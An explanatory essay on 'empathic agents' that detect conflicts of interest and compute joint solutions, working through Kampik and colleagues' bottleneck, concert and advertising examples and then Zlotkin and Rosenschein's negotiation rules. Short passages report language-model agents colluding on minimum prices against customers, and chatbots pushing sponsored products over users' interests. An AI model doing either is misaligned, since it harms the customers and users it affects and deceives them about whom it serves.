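# Empathic agents that foresee conflicts of interest and propose joint solutions

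## What an empathic agent is and what counts as a conflict of interest

An empathic agent is a computer program that checks, before it acts, whether its goals conflict with those of other programs or people, and if so, looks for a course of action they can all accept. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren of Umeå University gave the term this meaning in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019). They introduce the idea with two vehicles, A and B, that are about to enter a bottleneck with room for only one at a time.

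Each vehicle can drive or wait, so there are four joint actions (one choice for each party): A goes first, B goes first, both wait, or both drive and crash. A vehicle "wants" something only in the sense that it has a utility function, a rule that gives each joint action a number for how good it is for that vehicle. Both functions rank the crash last and the standstill just above it. They differ over who goes first, since each gives a slightly higher number to its own vehicle going first.

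In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no party gains by changing only its own part. The bottleneck has two, one where A drives and B waits, and one where B drives and A waits. A crash or a standstill is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by acting differently. But self-interest does not determine which of the two equilibria occurs, so two drivers who decide at the same moment, each expecting the other to brake, will still collide.

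A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from the standstill to either order of passage is a Pareto improvement, because even the vehicle that goes second gets through. Switching from one order to the other is not, because the vehicle that would have gone first now has to wait. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is most naturally the standstill, but it need not be. If both drivers would rather press on than give way, the disagreement point is the crash, and a driver who can convince the other that failing to agree means a crash will probably go first.

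If agent A considers only its own utility function, it might drive and trust B to stop. An empathic A also considers B's function, and waits if driving is worth more to B than to A. This comparison is difficult because doubling every number in B's utility function leaves B's preferences unchanged, yet could change which vehicle appears to gain more from driving. Kampik and colleagues therefore add a shared value system, a common standard by which the agents score consequences, to make their utilities comparable.

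### Empathy without the feeling

Calling this empathy needs some justification. In *Empathy*, the philosopher Amy Coplan (2011) defines empathy as imaginatively reconstructing what another person is going through in their particular situation "while maintaining clear self-other differentiation". The last condition excludes emotional contagion, as when a person in a panicking crowd starts to panic too and takes the panic for their own (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*).

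To keep self and other apart, a software agent must hold two utility functions without confusing them, and evaluate the second from the other agent's perspective. In *From Defining Empathy to Mapping Empathy*, Reiljan (2016) highlights Coplan's emphasis on imagining what the other person feels in their situation, rather than what one would feel there oneself. At the bottleneck, A has to work out how much waiting would harm B. If A is a delivery van and B is an ambulance, A needs to estimate the harm of delaying an ambulance, not a delivery van.

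Kampik and colleagues adopt only part of Coplan's account. Coplan holds that empathy is both cognitive and affective, and on Reiljan's reading the observer's feelings must also match the other person's. A utility function provides no such feelings. *Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2018), a companion paper about prototypes, explains that they wanted a "rationality-oriented" definition to avoid the technical ambiguity of definitions built on emotion. The definition they quote from Coplan is rationality-oriented enough, but the theory behind it is not, and a strict follower of Coplan would say that these agents lack empathy.

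Reiljan lists eleven different states that scholars have called empathy. Much of this variety fits into three components, which *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) calls cognitive, affective and motivated empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person wants or believes, affective empathy is having feelings linked to theirs, and motivated empathy is caring how they fare. Philosophers often classify this caring as sympathy. One component can be impaired without another. Some patients have trouble working out what other people know or believe but still respond normally to their emotions, and other patients show the reverse.

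An empathic agent needs to understand other parties but doesn't need to share their feelings. This understanding depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to represent what another party believes, wants and will do. In a classic test of this ability, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. Anyone who predicts that Sally will look in the basket has represented her false belief, without having to feel anything. Similarly, A can see that the ambulance should go first without feeling anxious on its behalf.

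How caring fits into the definition is harder to settle, because knowing what people want is as useful for outmaneuvering them as for helping them. Kampik and colleagues contrast their agent with an earlier one by Black and Atkinson, which learns the other party's preferences to choose more persuasive arguments. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from concern by using a weight, λ, to set how much another party's outcome counts in an agent's choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only that outcome counts). In its simulations, agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. At λ = 0, adding a model of the partner did not produce cooperation.

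That result is evidence against the idea that understanding alone will make agents considerate, but it leaves open whether concern is always necessary. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a hard case because, in any single round, a player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. At the bottleneck, even a completely selfish A has good reason to reach an agreement with B, since otherwise they may crash.

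Sounding warm does not make a chatbot an empathic agent. Schaich Borg and Read mention a customer-service product whose maker advertises "human empathy in every interaction". Warm wording is useful on websites where doctors answer questions, because a curt reply can leave patients too frightened or ashamed to seek more help. But as Albarracin and colleagues observe, a program can produce such wording from scripts and surface patterns without representing what the person wants. A kind message refusing a refund is no evidence that the program looked for a solution acceptable to both the customer and the shop. An empathic agent also need not use language, as when a vehicle gives way at a bottleneck.

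### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which no single joint action is best for every party. The test that Kampik and colleagues propose is mechanical: list the joint actions that are best for A, list those that are best for B, and see whether the lists overlap. In symbols, a conflict exists when

arg max u_A ∩ arg max u_B = ∅

where u_A and u_B are the two utility functions, "arg max" picks out the joint actions with the highest value, and ∅ is the empty set. (The 2019 chapter prints the condition the wrong way round, so that an overlap counts as a conflict. Its prose, and the 2018 paper, have it right.) At the bottleneck A's list holds one entry, "A drives, B waits", and B's list holds the opposite one, so the vehicles have a conflict of interest.

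Taken strictly, this test finds conflict nearly everywhere. Suppose B would get home slightly sooner if A turned round and took a twenty-mile detour. The lists do not overlap, so the test finds a conflict, but hardly anyone would say that A owes B the detour or that the two have a dispute to resolve. To address this, Kampik and colleagues add acceptability rules, which specify whether a party accepts a joint action, whatever its utility. On their looser definition, A faces a conflict only if every joint action that is best for A is unacceptable to somebody. This is much closer to ordinary usage, but what counts as a conflict now depends mostly on the rules. Kampik and colleagues say that the rules depend on the domain and that no general logic produces them.

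Agents also get in each other's way for reasons other than conflicting interests, such as misunderstanding. For example, B's driver is happy to wait and flashes the headlights to say so, but A's driver takes the flash for a warning and stops too. A clearer signal would fix this.

Parties with the same goal can also fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this miscoordination and demonstrate it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Both copies were trying to clear a path, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

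Agents may also disagree only about facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The evidence all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Since all four agents had the same goal, they needed only to pool their evidence better.

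Even with perfect signals, a single rulebook and identical information, A and B would each still do better by going first. This is why it matters to distinguish conflict from miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas greater capability may make the outcomes of conflict worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that shared standards and good error handling reduce miscoordination, while conflict follows from what the agents are maximising. It adds that under certain conditions such agents will "inevitably" drift into bad behaviour. The bottleneck example doesn't support a claim that strong, because the two vehicles can still pass in good order even though their payoffs conflict.

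Part of the difference is in terminology. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in which parties with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement. A conflict of interest is the situation before the outcome. For example, vehicles may have a conflict of interest over who goes first but avoid a conflict by quickly agreeing on an order.

Real cases often combine conflicting interests with a difference in what the agents know. The 2018 paper by Kampik and colleagues describes one program that chooses an advertisement and another that acts for the user and can refuse it. The first program has a rule that a vodka advertisement is acceptable. When the user's program objects with the single argument "Alcoholic", the first program withdraws the rule and makes a new proposal. Vodka still pays the advertiser's side better, so the interests are the same as before, but a fact about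 the user has changed what counts as acceptable.

### Where the problem arises now

The newest cases involve language-model agents, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that use tools to carry out an assigned task. When Anthropic told three of them to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages, each soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction. Their tasks did conflict, however, because the software could not end up in all three languages.

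Agents also buy and sell for people. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent that makes a concession in a negotiation gives up something that belongs to its principal. An affected party is anyone whose welfare the outcome changes, whether or not they take part. A joint solution can benefit the principals and harm other affected parties. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents running competing shops agreed on minimum prices, which was good for the shops but bad for their customers.

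The third and oldest setting is services that earn money by steering their users. Kampik and colleagues had such services in mind from the start, and in 2018 they were thinking of systems tuned to views and clicks. Since then the problem has reached AI assistants. According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers, and promised to label them and keep them separate from the answers. Without such a separation, a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

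*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when the company's revenue conflicts with the user's welfare. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time, and GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored alternatives during a purchase 94% of the time. The scenarios were constructed, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often real services do this. But the results show that a model can sound helpful to a user while working for someone else. An empathic agent in that position would have to notice that it serves two parties with different interests and find a recommendation both could accept.

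### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how to build an agent that can do this. Kampik and colleagues would have each agent model everyone's interests and reason from shared values to a joint action. In an older tradition, the agents remain self-interested and researchers focus on designing the rules under which they negotiate. Others include the welfare of other parties in the agent's own goal, which amounts to setting λ above 0. Some would give the search for an agreement to a neutral party.

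Four questions divide these views:

- Can an agent notice the clash, and learn what the others want, before it is too late to change course?
- Can anyone weigh one party's gain against another's loss?
- Who may make concessions on someone else's behalf?
- Whose welfare counts, and does it include people who have no part in the negotiation?

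## First view: model everyone's interests and reason from shared values

Kampik and colleagues would have both vehicles at the bottleneck do the same calculation. Each vehicle has both utility functions, a common standard for comparing them, and the rules about what is acceptable. It uses these to compute the best joint action, then carries out its own part. Because the inputs are the same, both vehicles reach the same answer, and one waits while the other drives, without negotiating.

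The best argument for this design is that a vehicle gains nothing by threatening to crash, because empathic agents rule out the crash before they compare the options. Otherwise, a driver can gain a bargaining advantage by being ready to crash, which has nothing to do with who would lose more by waiting. With empathic agents, a vehicle can improve its position only by pointing to a real consequence of waiting, such as delay to a patient on board.

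Software agents that allocate work in factories spend time negotiating with each other, and Kampik and colleagues suggest that empathic agents could settle such conflicts more efficiently through a shared calculation. They also propose using empathic agents in traffic situations that fixed rules do not cover, in health apps, and in social media, where an agent would mediate between a user's need for company and the provider's need for advertising revenue.

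The design also combines utilities with rules. An agent that only adds up utilities will accept almost any harm to one party if the gain to another is large enough. With rules, a designer can forbid some outcomes, or protect a patient's freedom to make an unhealthy choice, without finding the right utility for each.

### Two tests for a conflict

An empathic agent maximises its own utility until it detects a conflict, so a lot depends on how it detects one. The strict test finds a conflict when no joint action is best for both vehicles. The practical test, the looser one that uses the acceptability rules, finds a conflict for A when

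there is no x in arg max u_A such that acc_i(x) = true for every party i

where x is a joint action and acc_i is party i's acceptability rule. In words, someone objects to every joint action that is best for A.

The two tests give different results at the bottleneck. In the worked example, both vehicles reject the crash and the standstill, and both accept either vehicle going first. A's best outcome is to go first, which B accepts, so the practical test finds no conflict for A. It finds none for B either, because A accepts B going first. Yet if each vehicle acts on its own best outcome, they crash. The test's formula checks whether B would accept A's plan, but not whether B is about to follow a different one. The accompanying verbal definition comes closer to capturing this conflict, since it considers what happens when every agent pursues its own best outcome at once.

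### One scale for both vehicles

To make losses comparable, Kampik and colleagues split each utility function into two steps:

u_i(x) = q(c_i(x))

Here c_i(x) is the set of consequences that joint action x has for party i, and q is a scoring rule that turns consequences into a number. The scoring rule is part of the shared value system and is the same for everyone, so two parties can get different scores from the same joint action only if its consequences for them differ.

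In the example, A needs 20 time units to clear the bottleneck and B, which is twice as fast, needs 10. B therefore waits 20 units if A goes first, and A waits 10 if B goes first. Driving straight through scores 1, and each unit of waiting subtracts 0.01. An endless wait scores 0, and a crash scores minus infinity.

| Joint action | Consequence for A | Consequence for B | Utility (A, B) | Product | Acceptable to both |
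|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives, B waits | no wait | waits 20 | 1, 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| B drives, A waits | waits 10 | no wait | 0.9, 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Both wait | endless wait | endless wait | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| Both drive | crash | crash | −∞, −∞ | +∞ | no |

(In the 2019 chapter, the scoring table for A gives 0.9 for a wait of 20 units, while the one for B gives 0.8. A common scoring rule does not allow that, but A's wait is really 10 units, so this is evidently a slip.)

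The split stops A from claiming priority just by using bigger numbers, but somebody still has to judge that a unit of delay is equally bad for whoever suffers it. If B is an ambulance, "waits 20" is too coarse a description, and the value system needs a separate entry and score for a patient's delay. All the agents must also be able to observe the consequence in the same way.

That is plausible for minutes of delay but much less so for enjoyment. In their second example, about concerts, Kampik and colleagues skip the consequences and specify the utilities directly. Their JavaScript prototype does the same for the bottleneck example. They therefore use the shared scoring rule only once, in the paper's written version of the bottleneck example.

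### Three algorithms

Kampik and colleagues reach their final algorithm by way of two simpler ones, which they call naive and lazy.

A naive agent identifies the joint actions that are best for itself and checks whether any of them is acceptable to every party. If so, it does its own part in that joint action. If not, it does its part in the acceptable joint action with the highest product of utilities. At the bottleneck, A's best joint action is acceptable to both agents, so A drives. B's is too, so B also drives. They crash because each agent considers what the other would accept but not what the other will do.

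A lazy agent also forecasts what would happen if every agent went for its own best outcome. It compares that result with what it would get from the acceptable joint action with the highest product. If going for its own best outcome would leave it worse off, it chooses that joint action instead. Both vehicles forecast a crash, so they compare 0.8 with 0.9, and A waits while B drives.

This agent is lazy because it considers only each party's best outcomes and the highest product. The full algorithm is meant to consider the outcomes in between as well. A full agent removes the unacceptable joint actions, finds the Nash equilibria among the rest, and picks the equilibrium with the highest product. If there is no equilibrium, it picks the joint action with the highest product overall. At the bottleneck, both orders of passage are equilibria, so full agents compare the same two products as lazy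 ones and reach the same result.

Two equally fast vehicles would produce a tie. Kampik and colleagues have all agents break it the same way, by sorting the tied joint actions in reverse alphabetical order and taking the first. This puts "wait" ahead of "drive", so whichever vehicle is labeled A waits every time the two meet. A random choice would be fairer, but the agents would need an extra protocol to ensure they all act on the same draw.

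### Where the product and the equilibrium go wrong

An agent must remove unacceptable outcomes before it multiplies the two parties' values, because two negative values have a positive product, and an outcome bad enough for both parties would therefore score highly. In the last row of the bottleneck table, the crash is worth minus infinity to each vehicle. The product is plus infinity, in JavaScript as in ordinary arithmetic, so an agent that multiplied first would rate the crash above everything else. Finite values cause the same problem. If the crash were worth −10 to each vehicle, the product would be 100, which is still higher than 0.9.

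The full algorithm, as printed, can still have this problem. Kampik and colleagues use the filtered utilities to search for equilibria, but the fallback line, for games without an equilibrium, uses the unfiltered ones. In such a game, the agents could choose an outcome that is disastrous for both parties. Using the filtered utilities there too, as the lazy algorithm does, would fix the problem.

The equilibrium requirement has a cost of its own, which shows up in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. With no acceptability rules, the three algorithms behave as follows:

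- Naive agents both betray, since the best outcome for each is to betray a partner who cooperates.
- Lazy agents forecast that this would leave them with 1 each, compare it with the 3 each could have, and cooperate.
- Full agents betray, because mutual betrayal is the game's only equilibrium.

So the most elaborate algorithm does worse here than the lazy one, but a rule can fix this. If everyone regards betraying a cooperator as unacceptable, only mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal remain. Both are now equilibria, because any one-sided change leads to a forbidden outcome, and the product is nine times higher for mutual cooperation. For a full agent, cooperation in this game therefore depends on the rules it starts with. This fits Albarracin and colleagues' finding that modelling the partner did not produce cooperation by itself.

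Picking the equilibrium by its product also matters. In *Empathic Agents*, a doctoral research plan, Kampik (2019) restated the rule so that each agent looks for the acceptable equilibrium with the highest utility for itself. Taken literally, this brings back the crash, because each agent's best equilibrium is the one where it drives.

### The concert

Since lazy and full agents act alike at the bottleneck, Kampik and colleagues added an example meant to give a different result for each of the three algorithms. A and B each choose a concert of Bach, Stravinsky or Mozart. Hearing Bach together is worth 6 to A but 1.1 to B, who dislikes listening to A's appraisals of Bach. Hearing Mozart together is worth 3 to A and 4 to B. Hearing Stravinsky together is worth 5 to A and 2 to B, and hearing Stravinsky alone is worth 4 to A. Any other outcome is worth 1. However, the Stravinsky venue has banned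 A, so a rule makes it unacceptable for A to go there.

Naive agents split up, with A going to Bach and B to Mozart, and each gets 1. Lazy agents meet at Mozart because the product of their payoffs is higher there (3 × 4 = 12) than at Bach (6 × 1.1 = 6.6). The chapter reports that full agents choose Bach.

That last result does not follow from the story. With A shut out of Stravinsky, Bach together and Mozart together are both equilibria, since either listener would drop to 1 by going elsewhere. The full algorithm picks Mozart because it has the higher product.

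The reported result comes from the printed utility tables, which exclude B from Stravinsky instead of A. If A can still go to Stravinsky, A gets 4 by going alone instead of 3 by staying with B at Mozart. Going to Mozart together is then no longer an equilibrium, and Bach has the highest product of utilities among the remaining equilibria.

| Outcome | Utility (A, B) | Product | Equilibrium with A barred (as in the story) | Equilibrium with B barred (as in the tables) |
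|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Bach | 6, 1.1 | 6.6 | yes | yes |
| Both at Mozart | 3, 4 | 12 | yes | no |
| A at Stravinsky, B at Mozart | 4, 1 | 4 | not acceptable | yes |

With the ban on the right person, lazy and full agents agree, and the example distinguishes only the naive agents from the rest. In the printed version, the agents give up Mozart, which is far better for B, because A would gain by going elsewhere. That precaution makes sense if agents might do so. But Kampik and colleagues assume that every agent runs the same algorithm, and an agent that runs the lazy algorithm goes to Mozart and stays there. In their setting, B therefore gets a much worse outcome to prevent something that would not happen.

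The choice of Mozart in the story also depends on multiplying the utilities. Adding them would favor Bach, 7.1 to 7. Kampik and colleagues chose the product to bring in "some notion of fairness", but they accept that others may prefer a different rule.

### The reasoning loop

The algorithms need utility functions as input, and something has to carry out the solutions they produce. Kampik and colleagues sketch an architecture with three components to do this. The observer scans the surroundings, registers other agents and receives their utility functions, or estimates them from behaviour if they don't arrive. The negotiator looks for conflicts and works out a solution. The interactor deals with the other agent through whatever medium is available.

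The empathic agent treats the other agent as a black box and keeps a model of that agent's utility function and acceptability rules. It also has its own utility function and acceptability rules, and a model of the shared value system. At a real bottleneck, A's observer might recognise B as the faster vehicle, the negotiator would determine that B should go first, and the interactor would flash the headlights.

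The negotiator can either settle a conflict at once or first propose a solution to the other agent, depending on how confident it is that the solution is acceptable. This is sensible because asking takes time and a wrong guess can do harm. But Kampik and colleagues don't specify how confident the negotiator must be to act without asking, and that threshold could determine whether the vehicles crash at a bottleneck.

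### An advertiser's agent and a user's agent

Kampik and colleagues built their vodka example as a prototype in Jason, a framework for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They call the advertiser's agent the persuader and the user's agent the mitigator. A vodka advertisement is worth 3 to the advertiser and −100 to the user, while a university advertisement is worth 1 to the advertiser and 10 to the user.

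The two agents send each other these numbers, and each calculates which advertisement should run. The persuader then proposes its answer, and the mitigator compares it with its own. If the answers match, the advertisement runs; otherwise, the session ends. On the numbers alone, both agents choose the university advertisement, because multiplying the numbers gives 10 for the university and −300 for vodka. The advertiser gives up 2 units, and the user avoids a loss of 100.

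Kampik and colleagues treat the two sets of numbers as comparable and enter them by hand. A real advertiser could measure its 3 in revenue, but the −100, on which the whole result depends, is harder to obtain.

Problems arise when the agents have different acceptability rules. Suppose the persuader has a rule that a vodka advertisement is acceptable even when the university advertisement would serve the user better. A lazy persuader with that rule pursues its own best outcome and proposes the vodka advertisement. The mitigator lacks the rule and expects the university advertisement. In the basic prototype the session then ends, even though an advertisement exists that would benefit both sides.

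In the extended prototype, the agents argue about the rule using abstract argumentation. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory describes a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. The persuader's rule is one argument, and the mitigator's objection, "Alcoholic", attacks it. Nothing attacks the objection, so the rule is rejected, and the persuader recalculates and proposes the university advertisement.

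### Deciding which arguments survive

In a longer debate, agents can answer objections with counter-objections, so they need a method for deciding which arguments to accept. Kampik and colleagues want the method to reject an argument only if an accepted argument attacks it, and to give exactly one answer so that both agents end up with the same rules.

One candidate is what Dung calls a preferred extension, a set of arguments that do not attack each other, that together counter every attack on any of them, and that cannot be enlarged without losing either property. However, a debate can have several preferred extensions. Suppose the persuader's rule is that a steak advertisement is acceptable. The mitigator objects that it is too unhealthy, the persuader replies that it is healthy enough, and the mitigator uses its objection to attack the reply. The objection and the reply now attack each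 other. One preferred extension contains only the objection, and another contains the rule and the reply, so the agents would still disagree if each picked the one that suited it.

The grounded extension is always unique. To build it, an agent starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the arguments that these defend, and repeats until nothing changes. In the steak debate every argument is under attack, so the grounded extension is empty and the rule is not accepted. That seems reasonable for a debate that ended in a draw, but the grounded extension can also be empty when one side has clearly lost.

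Kampik and colleagues show this with a second steak debate:

1. The mitigator objects that the advertisement is too unhealthy.
2. The persuader replies that it shows quality meat.
3. The mitigator answers that the user prefers sweets.
4. The persuader says that this preference does not matter, and the mitigator disputes that.
5. The health objection also attacks the argument about sweets.

The mitigator's two objections now undermine each other. To survive, the argument about sweets would need help against the health objection. The only argument that attacks the health objection is the one about quality meat, and the argument about sweets attacks that one. So neither of the mitigator's objections can hold, and the only preferred extension contains the rule and the persuader's two replies. The grounded extension is still empty, because every argument has at least one attacker. (The printed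 list of attacks leaves out the mitigator's reply in step 4. Without it, the grounded extension would keep the rule as well.)

Kampik and colleagues therefore chose the maximal ideal extension, which is the largest set of arguments that counters every attack on it and lies inside every preferred extension. The two preferred extensions in the first debate share no arguments, so the maximal ideal extension is empty and the rule does not hold. The second debate has only one preferred extension, and the rule holds.

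This gives the agents a single answer, but it may be wrong, because the result depends only on the pattern of attacks and not on whether the steak is healthy. In the first debate the mitigator removed the rule by turning its objection against the reply, and it could do the same to any other direct reply. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to keep a rule, which suits a user facing an advertiser. But a dishonest agent could block a harmless permission in the same way. The prototype does not deal with dishonest agents, and it runs only one round of argument.

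### What the framework assumes

Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. Their agents can observe everything that matters, including the other party's utility function. All agents act once, at the same time. In the examples, all of them are empathic agents of the same design. A single number represents everything a party gains or loses, which the 2019 chapter calls an oversimplification.

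The argument about threats depends heavily on the agents being identical. If B is an ordinary selfish vehicle that always drives, A will still wait, because waiting is better for A than crashing. If B runs the algorithm but can misreport its circumstances, it can claim to have a patient on board instead of making a threat. The design therefore rewards false claims, rather than the willingness to risk a crash that bargaining rewards, unless the agents can check what they tell each other.

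Restricting the interaction to one moment rules out some natural compromises, such as taking turns, which people often do to settle small conflicts. A cannot give way today in exchange for going first tomorrow. Turn-taking would also remove the unfairness of the alphabetical tie-break.

The amount of computation is another worry, which Kampik and colleagues leave for future work. A full agent has to search all joint actions for equilibria, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two vehicles with two options each have four joint actions, but ten agents with five options each have nearly ten million.

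A critic could go further and object that these assumptions leave very little to solve. If every agent knows everyone's utilities on a common scale and runs the same program, one central computer could do the calculation once and send out instructions. I think the objection holds for open roads and the web.

It is weaker in closed settings, such as a factory, where one operator supplies all the agents. Kampik and colleagues say that assuming identical agents is permissible in closed environments.

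### What came after

In the doctoral plan, Kampik next planned to extend the framework to sequences of decisions, enable the agents to learn, and write software libraries for recommender systems, the programs that choose what a website shows its users. Kampik would then run simulations and, after that, study whether empathic agents improve real users' experience.

The closest work to that study is *Explaining Sympathetic Actions of Rational Agents*, by Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, in *Explainable, Transparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues, 2019). They call an agent's action sympathetic if the agent accepts less than it could get, leaving another party better off. An agent might do this because its designers made it altruistic, because it may encourage others to return the favour, or because the game has no equilibrium and somebody has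 to compromise. Kampik and colleagues ask whether the agent should explain such favours. An explanation ensures that people notice the concession, but it can also sound pretentious or make the favour look like an attempt to get something in return.

To test this, they had people play the ultimatum game with a humanoid robot. One player proposes how to split 100 coins, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Each person played six rounds, alternating roles with the robot. The robot accepted any offer above zero. Its first offer was 90 coins for itself and 10 for the person, and its later offers mostly mirrored the person's last proposal. For about half the participants, the robot also explained itself, introducing the 90/10 split with "Because I am nice".

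The researchers excluded two of the 21 participants because they already knew the game. Among the remaining 19, those who heard explanations rated the robot 3.6 out of 5 for niceness on average, against 3.1 for the others. They also ended up with slightly fewer coins (259 against 271), while the robot ended up with more (191 against 174). None of these differences was statistically significant. The sample was small, 18 of the 19 had a technical or scientific background, and the robot often had trouble understanding speech. If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would be a concern for empathic agents, because the explanations would lead people to like the robot more while earning less themselves.

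The study also provides little evidence about the framework itself, because the robot followed a fixed script with no conflict test, acceptability rules or shared value system. The study did not compare generous and selfish behaviour, although *Furhat* (Kampik, 2019), the documentation of the robot's code, describes a selfish mode that always offers a 99/1 split. *Explaining Sympathetic Actions*, a set of slides about the work by Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, announced a larger version of the experiment on the web.

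Development of the Jason prototype stopped early. A public code index, Ecosyste.ms' *Implementing empathic agents with Jason* (2018), dates the last change to March 2019. Others have since used "empathic agent" in its more familiar, emotional sense. *e-Genia3 An AgentSpeak extension for empathic agents* (Taverner, 2022) extends AgentSpeak, the programming language on which Jason is based, so that an agent chooses its plans partly according to its simulated emotions and personality. The extension keeps Coplan's separation of self and other by processing an agent's emotional responses to other agents' emotions separately from its other emotions.

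Later work at Umeå moved from resolving conflicts to checking conversations. In *A formal understanding of computational empathy in interactive agents*, Brännström developed a formal definition of empathy that a program can use to assess an interaction, and applied it to two well-being chatbots, Replika and Wysa. Brännström's university page, *Andreas Brännström*, lists a 2025 doctoral thesis on formal verification in human-agent interaction, which Nieves supervised, and a paper from the same year on verifying manipulation dialogues. That paper returns to the problem of software that steers its users. It treats steering as something to detect in a conversation, whereas in the 2018 prototype the two sides' agents agreed on an advertisement before the user saw it.

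## Second view: let self-interested agents negotiate under good rules

Empathic agents work best when they all run the same program. Nobody can arrange that on the open web, where different companies build agents for their own customers. An older line of research starts from this situation, letting each agent pursue its own goal and concentrating on the rules under which agents make deals.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein set out this approach in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996). In their view, good rules waste nothing, take little computation, treat all agents alike and need no central decision maker. Good rules are also stable, meaning that no company can gain by building its agent to depart from the recommended strategy. A selfish newcomer then does no damage, because it profits most by following the rules. A group of considerate agents lacks this protection.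 If a considerate agent keeps giving way to selfish ones, its owner will eventually want a tougher agent.

### Cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters

Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort encounters by what the agents could achieve together and what each could achieve alone. In their examples, two robots move blocks between slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, and so does putting one down. A white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2.

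In a cooperative encounter, both agents do better together than either would alone. Suppose one robot wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either robot by itself would first have to clear the other block out of the way, and would need four steps in total, counting each pickup and each putdown as one step. Together they can lift both blocks at once and swap them, which takes two steps each.

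In a compromise encounter, the agents can find a deal worth making, but each would rather act alone. Suppose each of two robots wants its block in the other slot, resting on another block instead of on the table. A robot acting alone could put its block on top of the other robot's with 2 units of work. To satisfy both, the robots must fetch two grey blocks to serve as bases, which brings the total to 8 units, with one robot doing 6 and the other doing 2.

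Whether the robots agree depends on what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call worth, the most work an agent would do to reach its goal. If the goals are worth 3 and 6, the robots will together do up to 9 units of work. The job takes 8, which leaves a surplus of 1. They split it by holding a lottery that gives the robot with the lower worth the lighter role with probability 7/8, so each robot expects to gain 1/2. The robot that wants its goal more also expects to do more of the work, which gives it a reason to understate its interest. The bottleneck is a compromise encounter too, since both vehicles can get through but each would prefer an empty road.

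In a conflict encounter, no deal that achieves both goals is worthwhile for both agents. Often no outcome can achieve both goals, as when one robot wants white on top of black in slot 2 and the other wants black on top of white in slot 1. A conflict encounter is much narrower than a conflict of interest, which exists even in the cooperative encounter because each robot would most prefer that the other did all the work.

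### Tossing a coin

Robots with incompatible goals can still make a deal about chances. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have them toss a weighted coin, after which the winner pursues its goal and the loser stands aside. Let w be the worth of an agent's goal, c the cost of reaching it alone, and p the probability that agent 1 wins. The expected gains are

p(w₁ − c₁) for agent 1 and (1 − p)(w₂ − c₂) for agent 2.

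If each goal is worth more than the effort it takes, both gains are positive for any p between 0 and 1. Without a deal, the blocks stay where they are and both agents gain nothing, so both prefer the toss.

The agents still have to agree on how to weight the coin. Zlotkin and Rosenschein favour rules that lead to the highest product of the two agents' gains. Here that product is p(1 − p) times a constant, which peaks at p = 1/2 whatever the worths and costs are, so the agents would toss a fair coin.

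A coin toss ignores how much each agent stands to gain, though an even chance seems fair. If one agent would gain 100 and the other 2, the toss yields 51 in total on average, while letting the first agent win every time would yield 100. The first agent could pay the second to stand aside, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents have no money. The toss also fails if the blocks are already where one agent wants them, because that agent will refuse to take part.

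Agents with incompatible goals may still have work to share before they toss. In another example, the robots disagree about where one block should go, but both also want to reverse a stack of two others. Each goal is worth 12 and would cost 10 to achieve alone. If they toss at once, each expects to gain 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner needs only 2 more to finish, and each robot expects to gain ½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (The paper prints 4, which leaves out the loser's share of the early work.)

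All of this relies on the loser keeping its promise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build agents to honour public commitments, and that somebody can monitor those commitments and enforce them if necessary.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The deal with the highest product of gains is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. A party's gain is what a deal gives it minus what it would get at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the solution is the x that maximises

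(u_A(x) − d_A) × (u_B(x) − d_B)

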